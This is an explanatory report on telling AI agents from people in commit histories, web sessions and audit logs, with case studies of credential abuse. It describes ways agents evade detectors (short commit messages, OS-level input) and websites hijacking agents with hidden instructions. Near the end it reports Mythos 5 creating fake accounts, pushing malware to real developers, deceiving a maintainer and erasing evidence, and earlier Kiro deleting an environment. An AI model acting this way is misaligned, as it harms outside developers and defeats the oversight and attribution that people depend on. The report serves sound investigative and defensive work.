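Real projects don't contain equal numbers. Horikawa and colleagues collected 7.8 million commits from 1,226 established projects, with about 2.8 million of the commits dating from June 2025 to August 2026. They labelled agents' commits by account or, for Claude Code, by trailer. They then hid the signatures, trained several detectors, and tested them on projects left out of the training.

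The best detector in the test had an AUC of 0.859. Given a random agent commit and a random human one, it would rate the agent's as more likely to be an agent's 86% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But agents had made only 5.9% of the commits in the test, and at the chosen cut-off only about a third of the commits the detector flagged were by agents (a precision of 0.332).

In 100,000 such commits, about 5,900 would be by agents. The detector would find about half of these (2,900) and would also flag about 5,900 commits labelled human. Two of every three flagged commits would apparently be flagged by mistake. If half of the commits were by agents, the same error rates would give a precision of almost 90%, which is why results from balanced samples look much better.

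The detectors relied mostly on the length of the agents' commit messages. In a typical project, the median Claude Code message had 73 words and the median human one had 10. When Horikawa and colleagues compared commits with similar message lengths and amounts of changed code, the AUC of their main detector for Claude Code fell from 0.786 to 0.543, close to guessing. A developer could presumably remove much of this signal by telling the agent to write short messages. Ghaleb similarly notes that a project's instruction file could ask the agent for a plain, human-like style.

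Detectors can also miss commits from agents that were not in their training data. When the training data contained no Claude Code commits, the detector with the best overall AUC scored 0.524 on them, which is close to chance. Another had an AUC of 0.702 but, at its chosen cut-off, found only 0.5% of Claude Code's commits. Performance also varies over time. A detector trained in June 2025 had an AUC for Copilot of 0.83 in July 2025, 0.61 in May 2026 and 0.78 in August 2026. The dip coincided with fewer standard Copilot phrases in the commit messages.

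These detectors could help a team decide which commits to review first. An accusation against a particular developer would need much better evidence.

### When the labels come from the missing lines

Investigators want to find agent commits that have no signature, but the studies mostly rely on commits that had one. Horikawa and colleagues removed the signature lines before testing, but they caution that detecting a commit whose signature was hidden isn't the same as detecting undisclosed use. Developers who switch off attribution may also rewrite the agent's messages or make smaller commits, and the data has no labeled examples of their work.

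Missing labels also affect the human group. If Ravi turned attribution off and Claude Code wrote a commit, the dataset would label it human. If a detector then correctly identified the agent, the study would count this as a mistake and understate the detector's accuracy. During training, though, the same commit would teach the detector to classify Claude Code's style as human. Horikawa and colleagues say they don't know the overall direction of the bias.

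Ghaleb found explicit signs of AI use in 334 (5.0%) of the 6,618 pull requests labelled "human". The developers had disclosed their agents, but the dataset missed this because it labelled pull requests by the account that submitted them. The 5% is therefore a minimum for mislabelled work, and doesn't estimate how much agent work went undisclosed.

Ghaleb's classifier gave 693 of the pull requests labelled as human, or 10.5%, a more than 50% chance of being an agent's. Explicit signs of AI use appeared in 18.8% of these, and in 39.1% of those with a score above 0.9. Ghaleb had removed such signs before training, which suggests that the classifier had learned to detect AI use from other features. Ghaleb treats 10.5% as an upper bound on the share written by agents, but the true share could be higher, because a classifier trained on these labels could also miss agents whose descriptions read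 like a person's.

### Estimates of undisclosed use

Researchers can look for undisclosed use of agents by checking projects for agents' configuration files, without studying style. A project that contains a file of instructions for Claude Code probably has at least one developer who uses it. *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) examined 12,794 projects started after August 2025 and found agent files, or signs that a project was keeping such files out of the repository, in 7,680 of them. Of those projects, 73% also had commits attributable to an agent.

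The other 27% had the files but no visible agent commits. Some of these developers may have tried an agent and given up. The team's earlier study, *Agentic Much?* (2026), considered hidden use more likely, because developers can easily stop the main agents from leaving traces, and some use an agent but make the commits themselves.

Robbes and colleagues used the 73% to estimate how many agent-using projects they had missed altogether. Among projects with no agent files, 1,510 had visible agent commits. If these were also only 73% of the agent-using projects in this group, the true number would be about 2,060 (1,510 ÷ 0.73). Adding these to the 7,680 projects with agent files raises the estimated share of projects using agents from 72% to 76%.

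This is a reasonable correction, but it assumes that projects without agent files disclose their agents as often as projects with them. Developers who want no trace of their agents would probably avoid both the files and the disclosure, which would make the estimate too low. The estimate also counts projects rather than commits, so a project with one agent trailer and a thousand unmarked agent commits would count as disclosed. None of these studies has a reliable figure for the share of commits that agents make without disclosure.

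### Who answers for the code

Open-source projects have responded with very different rules. The Linux kernel accepts code written with AI but separates responsibility for the code from information about the tool. Every kernel patch needs a `Signed-off-by` line, with which the submitter certifies that they have the right to contribute the code. Despite the name, this is typed text and not a cryptographic signature. The kernel's guidance on coding assistants bars agents from adding it. A person must review the code, sign off and take responsibility, and a separate line identifies the agent and model:

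```
Assisted-by: Claude:claude-opus-5.5
Signed-off-by: Ravi <ravi@example.com>
```

The `Assisted-by` trailer does not describe the tool as an author. Some agents can now add it. Crush, for example, lets users choose between `Assisted-by`, `Co-authored-by` and no trailer, according to *feat(config): migrate deprecated co_authored_by*, a change to its code.

Fedora's October 2025 policy also allows AI-assisted work and holds the contributor accountable for it. But Gentoo, another Linux distribution, banned such work in April 2024. In June 2025, QEMU, which makes software for running virtual machines, also decided to decline code believed to come from AI, because it doubted that contributors could certify their right to submit it.

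A ban is hard to enforce on code with no trailer. Horikawa and colleagues describe a pull request to an open-source media player that changed 95 files and added 8,770 lines. The maintainer closed it as probably AI-generated, and more than 240 people endorsed the maintainer's comment. The contributor said they had used AI only to complete lines of code while typing. The commits had no agent signature and contained nothing else that could show whether this was true.

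This difficulty supports the view that a project should hold the submitter responsible and not ask what wrote the code. A bug is equally harmful whether Ravi or Claude wrote it. The project needs somebody who understands the change, can answer questions about it and will fix it, and an agent whose session has ended can't do that. The rule works without detecting AI-written code, and it stops contributors from blaming the tool. It also gives people no reason to hide their use of AI, whereas a ban punishes those who are honest about it.

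But an investigator also needs to know which tool was involved. If the rule that marked customer 4182 as dead came from a mistake that one model often makes, searching for Ravi's name would find only Ravi's other changes, while searching for the model's name would find code from everyone who had used it. Khosravani and Mockus similarly argue for a standard line in Git that identifies AI tools, so that organisations using the software can check where its code came from. The submitter is still responsible when the tool is known, and a project can record both, as the kernel does with its two lines.

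When a disclosure line is optional, its absence still doesn't show whether someone wrote the code by hand or used AI without disclosing it. Horikawa and colleagues suggest that projects require disclosure and check for it automatically before accepting a change. If a project required every commit to include either the name of a tool or an explicit "none", a blank would no longer count as an answer. Ravi could still write "none" after using an agent, but he would be making a false statement under his own name.

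## Experiments on telling agents from people by their behaviour

When an agent works in Dana's browser session and doesn't sign its requests with Web Bot Auth, no credential distinguishes it from Dana. An investigator can then only try to infer from the visitor's behaviour whether software was acting. Possible clues include the timing and order of requests, how the browser set up its connection, and how the visitor typed, scrolled and moved the mouse.

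Several experiments in 2026 tested behavioural clues, and some identified agents with 100% accuracy. An investigator would rarely do as well, mainly because ordinary audit logs don't contain the signals that worked best.

### Which signals reach a log

Before a browser and a website exchange any pages, they agree on how to encrypt the connection, a step called the TLS handshake. The browser lists the encryption methods it supports, and the list and its order vary between programs and machines. The browser then sends requests with headers that describe the browser and the content it is requesting. The server can observe all of this, but it can observe the pointer's path or the rhythm of someone's typing only if the page contains a script that records them and sends them back.

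| Signal | How the server gets it | In an ordinary audit log? |
|---|---|---|
| Timing and order of requests | Directly | Yes |
| Request headers | Directly | Usually only the user-agent text |
| TLS handshake | Directly | Rarely, because someone has to set up the recording |
| Screen size, fonts and other browser properties | From a script in the page | No |
| Typing, scrolling and mouse movement | From a script in the page | No |

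A program that calls a service without opening its web pages reveals even less. *Proof-of-Agentness* (Xu and Li, 2026) lists only the request signals for such clients, because they load no page in which a script could run.

### Typing, scrolling and mouse movement

*FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, May 2026) compared seven browsing agents with 56 undergraduates. The agents were OpenAI's Atlas and ChatGPT Agent, Anthropic's Claude for Chrome, Perplexity's Comet (the agent in Amazon v. Perplexity), Manus, and two open-source agents, Browser Use and Skyvern.

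The researchers built a website with three tasks: booking a flight, shopping, and replying to a forum thread. Every visitor got a private address on the site, so the researchers knew who had produced each trace. Each agent completed 1,000 runs. The 56 students used their own computers and did each task three times. That would have produced 504 human traces, but the paper reports 546.

A script in the page recorded 418 features of the browser and 50 features of the visitor's behaviour. Wang and colleagues trained a classifier on 80% of the traces and tested it on the rest. It had to label each trace as one of the seven agents or as human. They also trained it on two tasks and tested it on the third:

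| Features | F1 on familiar tasks | F1 on an unfamiliar task |
|---|---|---|
| Browser | 0.82 | Not tested |
| Behaviour | 0.999 | 0.63 to 0.80 |
| Both | 1.00 | 0.93 to 0.97 |

The browser features were weakest because Atlas, Browser Use and Claude looked identical on the researchers' Mac. No agent had the same browser fingerprint as a student, but the students used different computers from the agents. An agent running as an extension in Dana's own browser would presumably have the same browser fingerprint as Dana.

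The behaviour was much more distinctive. The students' mice produced a continuous stream of positions, while the agents' pointers jumped straight to the next place to click. ChatGPT Agent, Atlas and Comet pasted text instead of typing it. ChatGPT Agent pasted with Ctrl+V even when its browser reported running on a Mac, where the shortcut is Cmd+V. Claude normally filled a whole field at once. When instructed to use the keyboard in the forum task, it typed with less than a millisecond between keys.

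The agents' and students' results overlapped on other measures. Manus and Skyvern pressed the delete key about as often as the students did, and ChatGPT Agent scrolled further and for longer on average.

Many of these habits are design choices in the agents' code. For example, Skyvern inserts most of a long text directly and types only the last 20 characters, and Browser Use waits a fixed time between keystrokes. A developer could change either behaviour in an afternoon, and the classifier would then need new training data.

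The drop on unfamiliar tasks matters to investigators, who can't choose what the agent was doing. Wang and colleagues note that adding the browser features largely prevented the drop, because those features don't depend on the task. But the local agents' browser features mostly reflected the computers they ran on, and the same computers ran all three tasks, so the classifier might do worse on agents running on other people's computers.

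Xu and Li ran a stricter but smaller test. They recorded 720 visits to a test shop by twelve people, several agents and several ordinary bots. They trained four classifiers on eight of the people and two of the three tasks, then tested them on the other four people and the third task. Average accuracy was 95.8%. Every classifier labelled all 24 human test visits correctly, and the only mistakes were classifiers confusing agents and bots with each other.

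### Why Cloudflare detected only one agent

Wang and colleagues also turned on the free bot controls from Cloudflare, a company that protects websites, and sent the seven agents back to their site. Cloudflare fully blocked only Manus, and the other six finished their tasks. Manus was in Cloudflare's directory of verified bots, so Cloudflare probably recognised it by the identity it declared. Cloudflare also blocked some requests linked to Claude and Comet, but these came from the companies' servers, not the browsers doing the tasks.

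FP-Agent detected all seven agents, but it had a large advantage because it had been trained on the same agents on the same site. The two Cloudflare controls were mainly meant to block AI crawlers, search bots and assistants.

The result also predates Cloudflare's rollout of Precursor, a script that runs in the page and updates a visitor's bot score throughout the session. Cloudflare's *Precursor introduces session-based bot detection* (2026) announced in July that the script was rolling out to all customers. *Introducing Precursor*, by Elmore and Wolters, presents it as a way to detect agents, so "one of seven" may not reflect Cloudflare's current performance.

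### Handshakes, headers and timing

A company with no script in its pages has to rely on the signals that reach its server. Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Agent Are You?*, tested these signals separately in June 2026 with a system called MARK. They ran six agents 30 times each: AutoGen, Browser Use, Skyvern, and agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. They also recorded 30 people and 90 sessions by three traditional web crawlers.

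Their website had seven pages with deliberately awkward features. On one, a button appeared only when the pointer was over a panel. On another, the hidden labels of the answer buttons contradicted the visible text. The classifier produced these results:

| Features | Overall accuracy | F1 for people |
|---|---|---|
| Timing of requests | 85.7% | 0.54 |
| TLS handshake | 76.7% | 0.97 |
| Request headers | 82.0% | 0.95 |
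| Behaviour in the page | 100% | 1.00 |
| All four | 100% | 1.00 |

The last two rows leave out the crawlers, which don't run scripts.

The Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT agents were easy to spot from their headers, which identified the browser as "headless" Chrome, meaning Chrome running without a visible window, and omitted the user's preferred language. But the agents' network signals were so similar to each other that the classifier got an F1 of zero for Gemini when it used only handshakes or only headers. The handshake also depends partly on the computer, because Chrome orders its encryption methods to suit the processor.

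The classifier may have scored highly on people because it learned to recognise one laptop instead of human browsing. To keep participants' network addresses out of the logs, Kang and colleagues had everyone use the same laptop, which belonged to the researchers. When the researchers removed the features most likely to identify a machine, the F1 for people fell from 0.97 to 0.84 on handshakes and from 0.95 to 0.94 on headers. In Xu and Li's study, where people used their own devices, ordinary Chrome had the same network fingerprints as several automated clients.

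The perfect score for behaviour also depended on the website. Four of the six agents skipped the final scenario in all 30 runs, and the features included which pages a visitor had opened, so the missing page could help identify them. A normal shop has no fixed sequence of seven pages, so this clue wouldn't exist there.

After three requests, MARK's macro F1, the average across all the groups, was above 60%. A website could use this early guess to decide whether to show a visitor sensitive content, but it would be poor evidence about who placed an order.

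Timing is the only one of the four kinds of signal that nearly every audit log keeps, and it was the worst at identifying people. Xu and Li found that agents paused for a median of 3.2 seconds between requests and people for 0.6 seconds, but whole visits took about the same time, 44 seconds for agents and 39 for people. They consider timing unreliable because software can easily change it.

### Detecting automation instead of a model

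In *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* (July 2026), Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues found that a classifier could detect every agent in their study without the four measures they had designed to capture long pauses followed by bursts of activity. One might expect this pattern from agents because they have to wait while their models compute the next action.

They used 1,025 sessions in which Claude controlled Chrome through Playwright, a tool that lets a program operate a browser. For comparison, they used recordings of people solving CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep bots out, and simulated sessions by traditional bots. They then removed features one at a time until detection failed. Two were enough to find every agent without mistaking a person or bot for one:

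- the number of mouse-movement events per second
- the variation in how long the visitor held down the mouse button

People using a physical mouse make many small movements and hold the button down for varying lengths of time, whereas Playwright produces few movements and nearly uniform clicks. Choudhary and colleagues acknowledge that the detector was therefore recognising browser automation, not a model's reasoning. If Ravi wrote an ordinary Playwright script to test a website, the detector might well label it an agent. Two of Xu and Li's four classifiers made this kind of mistake. Of 360 bot visits, one labelled 46 as agents and the other 47.

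Choudhary and colleagues also tried to disguise the agent in four ways:

1. It followed curved pointer paths, with human-like clicks and random delays.
2. It used pointer paths from a neural network trained on human movements.
3. It added small tremors and human-like timing to those paths.
4. It replayed recordings of real people's mouse movements.

The classifier still detected all 1,274 disguised sessions, but the agent used Playwright in every one. Choudhary and colleagues think an agent could probably escape detection by sending its input through the operating system, as a physical mouse does. They give Anthropic's computer-use tool as an example but didn't test it.

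Another weakness is that the human recordings show people solving these puzzles with only the mouse, without typing or scrolling. Removing the typing and scrolling features didn't reduce detection, but people may also move the mouse much less when reading a long article than when solving a puzzle.

In the study, the researchers trained four classifiers to sort visitors into humans and bots, as older detectors do, with no category for agents. Three of them labelled between 30% and 39% of the agent sessions as human. An investigator shouldn't treat a "human" result from such a detector as evidence that Dana was at the keyboard.

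A website can also test for a language model directly. Xu and Li wrote questions about reports of roughly 600 to 1,100 words. Eight models answered 96.5% of them correctly, while two simple scripts answered 21% and 4%. Each model's median response time was between 1.4 and 6.1 seconds, far too quick for a person to have read the report. However, a script could call a model to pass the test and then do the rest of the work itself.

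### Identifying the model behind an agent

In May 2026, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues tried to identify an agent's model from its behaviour alone (*Known By Their Actions*). They had 14 models answer questions on Wikipedia and shop on Amazon through the same harness, and used a script to record clicks, scrolling, key presses and page changes.

The highest reported F1, 96%, was for the model that was easiest to identify, on one set of tasks. The average across all 14 models was between 73% and 79%, depending on the tasks. That is still far better than guessing, which would be right about 7% of the time.

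Timing was the strongest clue, because the models differed in how long they paused and how much their pauses varied. Random delays made a trained classifier much less accurate, but training it on delayed sessions restored most of its accuracy. The classifier then relied more on what the agent did, such as where it clicked.

A classifier trained on one harness did little better than chance on another, although training on both brought the average F1 back to between 0.74 and 0.81. The average F1 also rose with the length of the session, from 0.27 after 10 recorded events to 0.56 after 50 and 0.72 after 100, so a quick deletion would reveal little about the model.

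Lugoloobi and colleagues assumed the visitor was already known to be an agent, and they included no human sessions. Their method also doesn't identify whose agent it was or which run it came from. They were mostly worried about attackers, because a malicious website that recognised a model could hijack the agent by choosing hidden instructions known to work on that model. The script that would help such a website could also help a company investigate an agent.

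### Few tests on cloud, API and shell logs

Many agents never open a web page. For example, crm-tidy deletes records through a programming interface (API), and coding agents run commands in a shell. There seems to be no published test of how well behaviour separates agents from people in cloud or API audit logs. These logs contain the timing and order of actions, but engineers also use scripts that act at machine speed. Deleting 400 files in a minute would therefore be good evidence of software but weak evidence of an agent.

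The closest test on shell activity is *LLM Agent Honeypot* (2024), which used a decoy server to attract attackers. To detect agents, the server displayed text designed to change a language model's behaviour and measured how quickly the visitor responded. Over three months it recorded more than eight million interactions through SSH, a common way to log in to a remote machine, and flagged only a handful of sessions as possibly run by agents.

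One suspect responded in a median of 1.7 seconds. Another also followed the planted text but often waited more than ten seconds between commands, which the researchers thought more typical of a person. They couldn't check either judgement because they didn't know who the attackers were, so the study gives no error rate. Investigators also can't use this method on an old log if no text was planted at the time.

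Canale and Soulis (2026), in *Detecting Shadow AI*, studied the computer where an agent runs instead of the service it contacts. They argue that every agent has a "behavioural twin", the same program connected to a non-AI service. A software installer, for example, also keeps a connection open and runs commands. On a test bench with 12 artificial agents, 3 AI components and 9 harmless workloads, two rules based only on behaviour flagged every twin.

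Their own detector also checked whether the program was connected to a known AI service. It flagged none of the twins and found every agent in most of its five runs. When agents connected only occasionally, it found them in only about one scan in three. For some AI services, it could identify the connection for only one to five minutes afterwards.

Canale and Soulis used one workstation and consider the test too small to rank detectors. Even so, a record that a program on Dana's laptop contacted an AI service at 01:59 and then started a shell would be better evidence of an agent than the timing of requests to the database, though someone has to collect that record at the time.

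### How a 1% error rate produces 9,900 false alarms

Suppose a company checks a million sessions, 1% of them by agents, using a detector with 99% recall and a 1% false-positive rate. The detector would correctly flag 9,900 of the 10,000 agent sessions. It would also wrongly flag 9,900 of the 990,000 human sessions, so half of its alarms would be false.

The general formula, where *s* is the share of sessions by agents, *r* the recall and *f* the false-positive rate, is:

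```
precision = (r × s) / (r × s + f × (1 − s))
```

As with agent-written commits, precision falls when agents are rarer. For the same detector and a million sessions:

| Share of sessions by agents | Agents flagged | People flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99,000 | 9,000 | 92% |
| 1% | 9,900 | 9,900 | 50% |
| 0.1% | 990 | 9,990 | 9% |

When agents make up 1% of sessions, 99% of a detector's alarms can be correct only if it wrongly flags no more than about one human session in 10,000. None of these experiments included enough people to establish such a low rate. If a detector makes no mistakes on *n* human sessions, its true false-positive rate could plausibly be as high as about 3/*n* (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). That limit is about 12% for Xu and Li's 24 test visits, 10% for Kang and colleagues' 30 people and 3% for the roughly 109 human traces in Wang and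 colleagues' test. Confirming a rate of one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 human sessions without a mistake. The real uncertainty is greater, because several sessions often came from the same person.

A detector is more useful for checking a specific suspicion than for searching everyone's sessions. Suppose the company knows that an agent was running on Dana's laptop at 02:00, and thinks Dana and the agent are equally likely to have deleted the record. An alarm from the same detector would raise the probability that the agent did it from 50% to 99%. This assumes that the 1% false-positive rate applies to Dana.

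### People and agents missing from the experiments

A false-positive rate is an average, and a detector may repeatedly mistake the same few people for agents. Wang and colleagues tested only undergraduates, and Xu and Li recruited all twelve participants from their own institute. None of these studies describes testing people who use assistive technology.

People who use assistive technology could easily resemble an agent. Dictation software can insert a whole phrase at once. Someone who can't use a mouse may press buttons with the keyboard, producing clicks with no pointer movement before them. Even a password manager fills in a field without any typing. A company that treated these signs as proof could wrongly accuse a disabled employee of using an agent every time they logged in.

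The detectors can also identify only the agents in their training data. FP-Agent always assigns one of eight labels, so it would label an unfamiliar agent as either human or the wrong agent. Lugoloobi and colleagues tested whether a classifier could detect that a model was missing from its training data. It usually did better than chance, but for one model it did worse than chance on three of the four sets of tasks.

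The agents a detector was trained on can also change. ChatGPT Agent's browser fingerprint changed during Wang and colleagues' experiment, and Kang and colleagues didn't test MARK on later versions of its agents. Detectors of agent-written commits have the same problem. A company investigating an action from six months ago would need both the original signals from the session and a detector trained on the agent versions in use at the time. Keeping those signals means storing detailed records of how employees or customers type and move their mice.

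### When a person and an agent share a session

All of these experiments gave each session a single label. In practice, people often start a task, let an agent continue, and then step in to correct it. Suppose Dana uses a browser agent to buy monitors:

```
14:02:10  opens the shop                    Dana
14:02:45  compares eight monitors           agent
14:04:30  changes the quantity from 1 to 2  Dana
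14:04:52  places the order                  unknown
```

The shop receives the same cookie throughout the session. A detector that labelled the whole session "agent" would be right about most of the activity but could be wrong about who placed the order, which is the only part likely to lead to a dispute.

The shop could classify shorter periods instead, but would have less evidence for each one. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, accuracy kept improving for about one minute when the classifier used both browser and behavioural features, and for about three minutes when it used behaviour alone. Placing an order takes one click, and the pointer's movement just before it might show whether a person or Playwright clicked, though a person using a touchscreen or keyboard would leave no such movement.

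Cloudflare's *Precursor* describes a script that repeats its checks throughout the session. This suits sessions where control passes between a person and an agent better than a single label at the end. To use the result in a later investigation, the shop would have to save the score from the moment of the order with the order record.

Knowing whether Dana or the agent clicked wouldn't show whether she had authorised the purchase, because she could have told the agent to place the order.

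## Surveys and incident reports on shared and borrowed credentials

A company that gives each agent its own credential doesn't need to use mouse movements to tell whether Dana or crm-tidy was acting. Surveys suggest that many companies do this for only some of their agents, or for none.

### How many companies let agents borrow identities

In January 2026, the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, surveyed 228 IT and security professionals online. Agents used shared service accounts in 43% of organisations, workload identities in 52%, and human users' identities in 31% (Cloud Security Alliance, *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human*, 2026). These figures add up to 126%, so some organisations must have given more than one answer. They are also percentages of organisations, not agents, so a company where one of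 201 agents uses a shared account counts as much towards the 43% as a company where 200 of them do.

The headline figure is that 68% of respondents "can't clearly distinguish between human and AI agent activity", but the press release doesn't include the question or the possible answers. Security Point Break (2026), a security news site, reported that 68% couldn't "very clearly" tell the two apart. If the options included "somewhat clearly", the 68% would include people who chose it, and the finding would be much weaker than the headline.

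Aembit, which paid for the survey and helped write the questions, sells identity software for agents and so profits from concern about agent identity. That doesn't make the figures wrong, and Cloud Security Alliance staff analysed the answers. The sample was also small. With 228 respondents, the 68% figure would have a margin of error of about six percentage points even if the sample were random, which is unlikely for an online survey of professionals.

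Other surveys measure worry more than practice. Cloud Security Alliance (2026) announced in February that 84% of organisations in a survey commissioned by Strata Identity, another identity company, doubted they could pass an audit of agents' behaviour or access controls. That doesn't show they would fail, and a company could have doubts because its agents have too much access, even if its logs identify them perfectly. In the 2025 State of the API survey by Postman, which sells tools for building APIs, 45.95% of developers were worried about AI systems sharing or leaking credentials, but the survey didn't establish how often that happens.

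People who buy security products can't report agents they don't know about. TechIntelPro describes another Cloud Security Alliance survey, in which 68% of respondents were highly confident that they could see their organisation's agents, yet 82% had discovered unknown agents in the past year. If the same people answered both questions, at least half of them (68 + 82 − 100) were highly confident and had also discovered unknown agents. Some may have been confident because they had just found the missing agents, but confidence is still a poor measure of what a company can see.

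Someone who has never looked at the client identifier in an OAuth log might make the opposite error and report that agents and people look the same, even though the identifier distinguishes them. A better test would be to give staff log entries from known sources and count how many they attribute correctly.

The Aembit survey is more useful on what companies do after something goes wrong, because respondents are likely to know their own procedures. The most common way to contain an agent was to disable its identity or revoke its tokens (49%), followed by shutting down its computing environment (42%). Both can interfere with attribution. Revoking the key to svc-sales would stop all six programs that use it, and shutting down an environment could destroy the agent's trace unless the company had stored a copy elsewhere.

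### The AWS outage and Kiro

In December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, a service that shows customers their spending, broke down in one region in mainland China. The Financial Times later linked the outage to Kiro, Amazon's coding agent. According to GeekWire, the newspaper's four sources described a 13-hour interruption and said that engineers had let Kiro make changes and that Kiro had decided to "delete and recreate the environment".

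Amazon replied that the cause was user error, specifically a misconfigured role, and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. A spokesperson told The Stack that an engineer was using a role with broader permissions than expected, and called this "a user access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue".

Both accounts could be true, because the newspaper's sources identified the software that chose to delete the environment, while Amazon explained why AWS's controls allowed the deletion. Amazon doesn't say in its post who or what issued the command, but The Decoder quotes the company as calling it "a coincidence that AI tools were involved", so it concedes that they were.

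The most important missing fact is whether a person approved the deletion. The spokesperson said that Kiro requests authorisation by default before it acts. The engineer may have approved the command without understanding it, or somebody may have changed the default. A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let the agent resolve issues without human intervention, which supports the second explanation but doesn't prove it.

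AWS wrote an internal report on the outage but never published it, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*. So outsiders don't know which identity the logs recorded. If Kiro used an ordinary role session, CloudTrail would have recorded the role and perhaps the engineer, and a command from Kiro could have looked the same as one the engineer typed.

The Financial Times also reported that AI tools had been involved in a second outage. Amazon called the claim that this outage affected AWS "entirely false", and a spokesperson then told GeekWire that it had happened elsewhere in Amazon. After later reports about outages on its shopping site, Amazon said that only one of those incidents had involved AI tools and again blamed a user's error. A count of agent incidents based on the causes that companies announce would omit both that incident and the Cost Explorer outage, although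 agents or other AI tools were involved in each.

### Salesloft Drift: thieves with a trusted program's tokens

Drift is an AI chat agent from the sales software company Salesloft. Many customers had connected it through OAuth to their customer records in Salesforce. In August 2025, thieves got hold of the tokens for these connections. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how the thieves used the tokens between 8 and 18 August to export large amounts of data, which they searched for passwords and for keys to other services. Google knew of more than 700 organisations that might have been affected (The Hacker News, 2025).

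The chat agent wasn't the thief. But Salesforce received valid tokens for Drift, so the thieves' activity appeared under the "Drift connection user", the account through which a customer had given Drift access. Simplified, and using an address and a user-agent text from Google's list of clues, the entries would differ like this:

```
DRIFT       user=drift-connection  app=Drift  action=query
            ip=(Drift's usual address)  software=(Drift's usual text)

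THIEF       user=drift-connection  app=Drift  action=query
            ip=185.220.101.133
            software="Salesforce-Multi-Org-Fetcher/1.0"
```

Google's investigators listed 20 network addresses, of which 18 were exit points of Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. A sales chat agent has no obvious reason to use Tor, so these addresses were strong evidence that someone else was using its credentials. One of the other two was weaker evidence because it belonged to AWS, where many legitimate programs also run.

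The investigators also listed four user-agent strings and marked two as malicious. The other two were the names of common Python libraries, which legitimate programs also send. The thieves could have copied Drift's string, but they made little effort to look like Drift, which made them easier to find.

The thieves deleted the query jobs they had run, but this didn't affect Salesforce's logs. Customers could still look for the queries there, although Larsen and colleagues advised them to open a support case with Salesforce to get the exact text. The thieves typically counted the accounts, sales opportunities, users and support cases before downloading the records. This order suggests somebody exploring an unfamiliar database, whereas Drift would presumably have been programmed to request the data it needed.

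Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's tokens on 20 August. On 28 August, Google's investigators confirmed that the thieves had also taken tokens for Drift's email connection and had used them on 9 August to get into a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. A customer who had checked only the Salesforce log would have missed the access to email accounts. The investigators track the thieves as UNC6395 but don't identify them.

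### A Microsoft flaw that put an administrator's name on a stranger's changes

A flaw in Microsoft Entra, CVE-2025-55241, shows what impersonation tokens can leave in a victim's log, though it didn't involve an AI agent. The security researcher who found it described it in *One Token to rule them all* in September 2025.

Microsoft's own services use undocumented "Actor tokens" to act for users when the services exchange requests. The email service Exchange, for example, gets an Actor token from Microsoft and places it inside a second token that names a user. The second token has no signature, so for 24 hours whoever holds the Actor token can write any user's name in it without going back to Entra, Microsoft's identity service. Microsoft didn't log when it issued Actor tokens, and nobody could revoke one before it expired.

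One of the services that accepted these tokens, an older interface called Azure AD Graph, also failed to check which customer an Actor token came from. An attacker could have proceeded as follows:

1. Get an Actor token in a test account of their own.
2. Find the victim company's public identifier and an internal number for one of its users, which attackers could guess because Microsoft assigned the numbers in sequence.
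3. Write a token that names this user and ask for a list of the company's administrators.
4. Write another token that names one of those administrators.
5. Read or change almost anything in the company's Entra directory.

Only a change in step 5 would have appeared in the victim's records. Azure AD Graph didn't log requests to read data, so an attacker could have copied personal details, security policies and the recovery keys for encrypted laptops without leaving any entry. The entry for a change would have looked roughly like this:

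```
operation            Add user
initiatedBy
  userPrincipalName  admin@victim.example
  displayName        Office 365 Exchange Online
```

The first name belongs to the administrator whom the attacker impersonated, and the second to Exchange, the service whose token the attacker used. Neither made the change. A reader who checked only the user name would have blamed the administrator, but the mismatch between the two names is a useful warning. The researcher and two colleagues wrote a search that looks for changes by a "user" whose display name is that of a Microsoft service.

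A match can be legitimate, because some Microsoft products use Actor tokens for ordinary work, such as creating a group at an administrator's request. The search therefore leaves out group changes, so it would miss an attacker who changed only groups. Elastic's detection rule for the same mismatch, *Entra ID Actor Token User Impersonation Abuse*, also carries a warning that some matches are legitimate.

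The researcher reported the flaw on 14 July 2025, and Microsoft fixed it worldwide three days later. Microsoft found no sign in its internal records that anyone had abused it. Customers can check their own logs for changes made through the flaw, but those logs would not show whether anyone had read their data, so for that they have to rely on Microsoft's finding.

### The accounts that Mythos 5 invented

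The thieves in the Drift case borrowed an existing identity, but in July 2026 a model made up new ones during an evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models. AISI was measuring how well seven models could break into a simulated network. It had allowed internet access and switched off the safeguards that normally stop models from carrying out cyberattacks.

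UK AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, counts 19 actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that these 17 occurred in nine of the model's 43 runs.

In the most serious run, Mythos 5 noticed that a machine in the test network was contacting GitHub. Constantin (2026) explains in *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* that the model looked for a project whose software the machine might be downloading, and chose one whose developers had nothing to do with the test. It used Tor and a proxy service to get past GitHub's sign-up checks, then submitted a change containing hidden malware. It also created other accounts to praise the change and press the maintainer to accept it.

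A GitHub user recognised the malware and warned about it publicly. The model then rewrote its code history to remove the evidence, claimed it had included the file by accident, and arranged more endorsements. According to The Record's *Anthropic AI agent faked identities, phished real developers*, the model timed the endorsements to look like independent opinions. The maintainer refused the change.

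### What the maintainer could have known

The maintainer could see several accounts, their comments and the proposed code. GitHub's records correctly showed the maintainer which account had posted each item, but not that one program controlled all the accounts or that it was running on a British government computer. GitHub could presumably see more, such as the IP addresses used to create the accounts, but Tor and the proxy would have hidden AISI's network from GitHub too.

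The maintainer might have guessed from the style of the messages that an AI was involved, but the studies of unsigned commits found that style is poor evidence in a single case. The people who caught the malware recognized it from the content of the change, and they didn't need to know who had written it.

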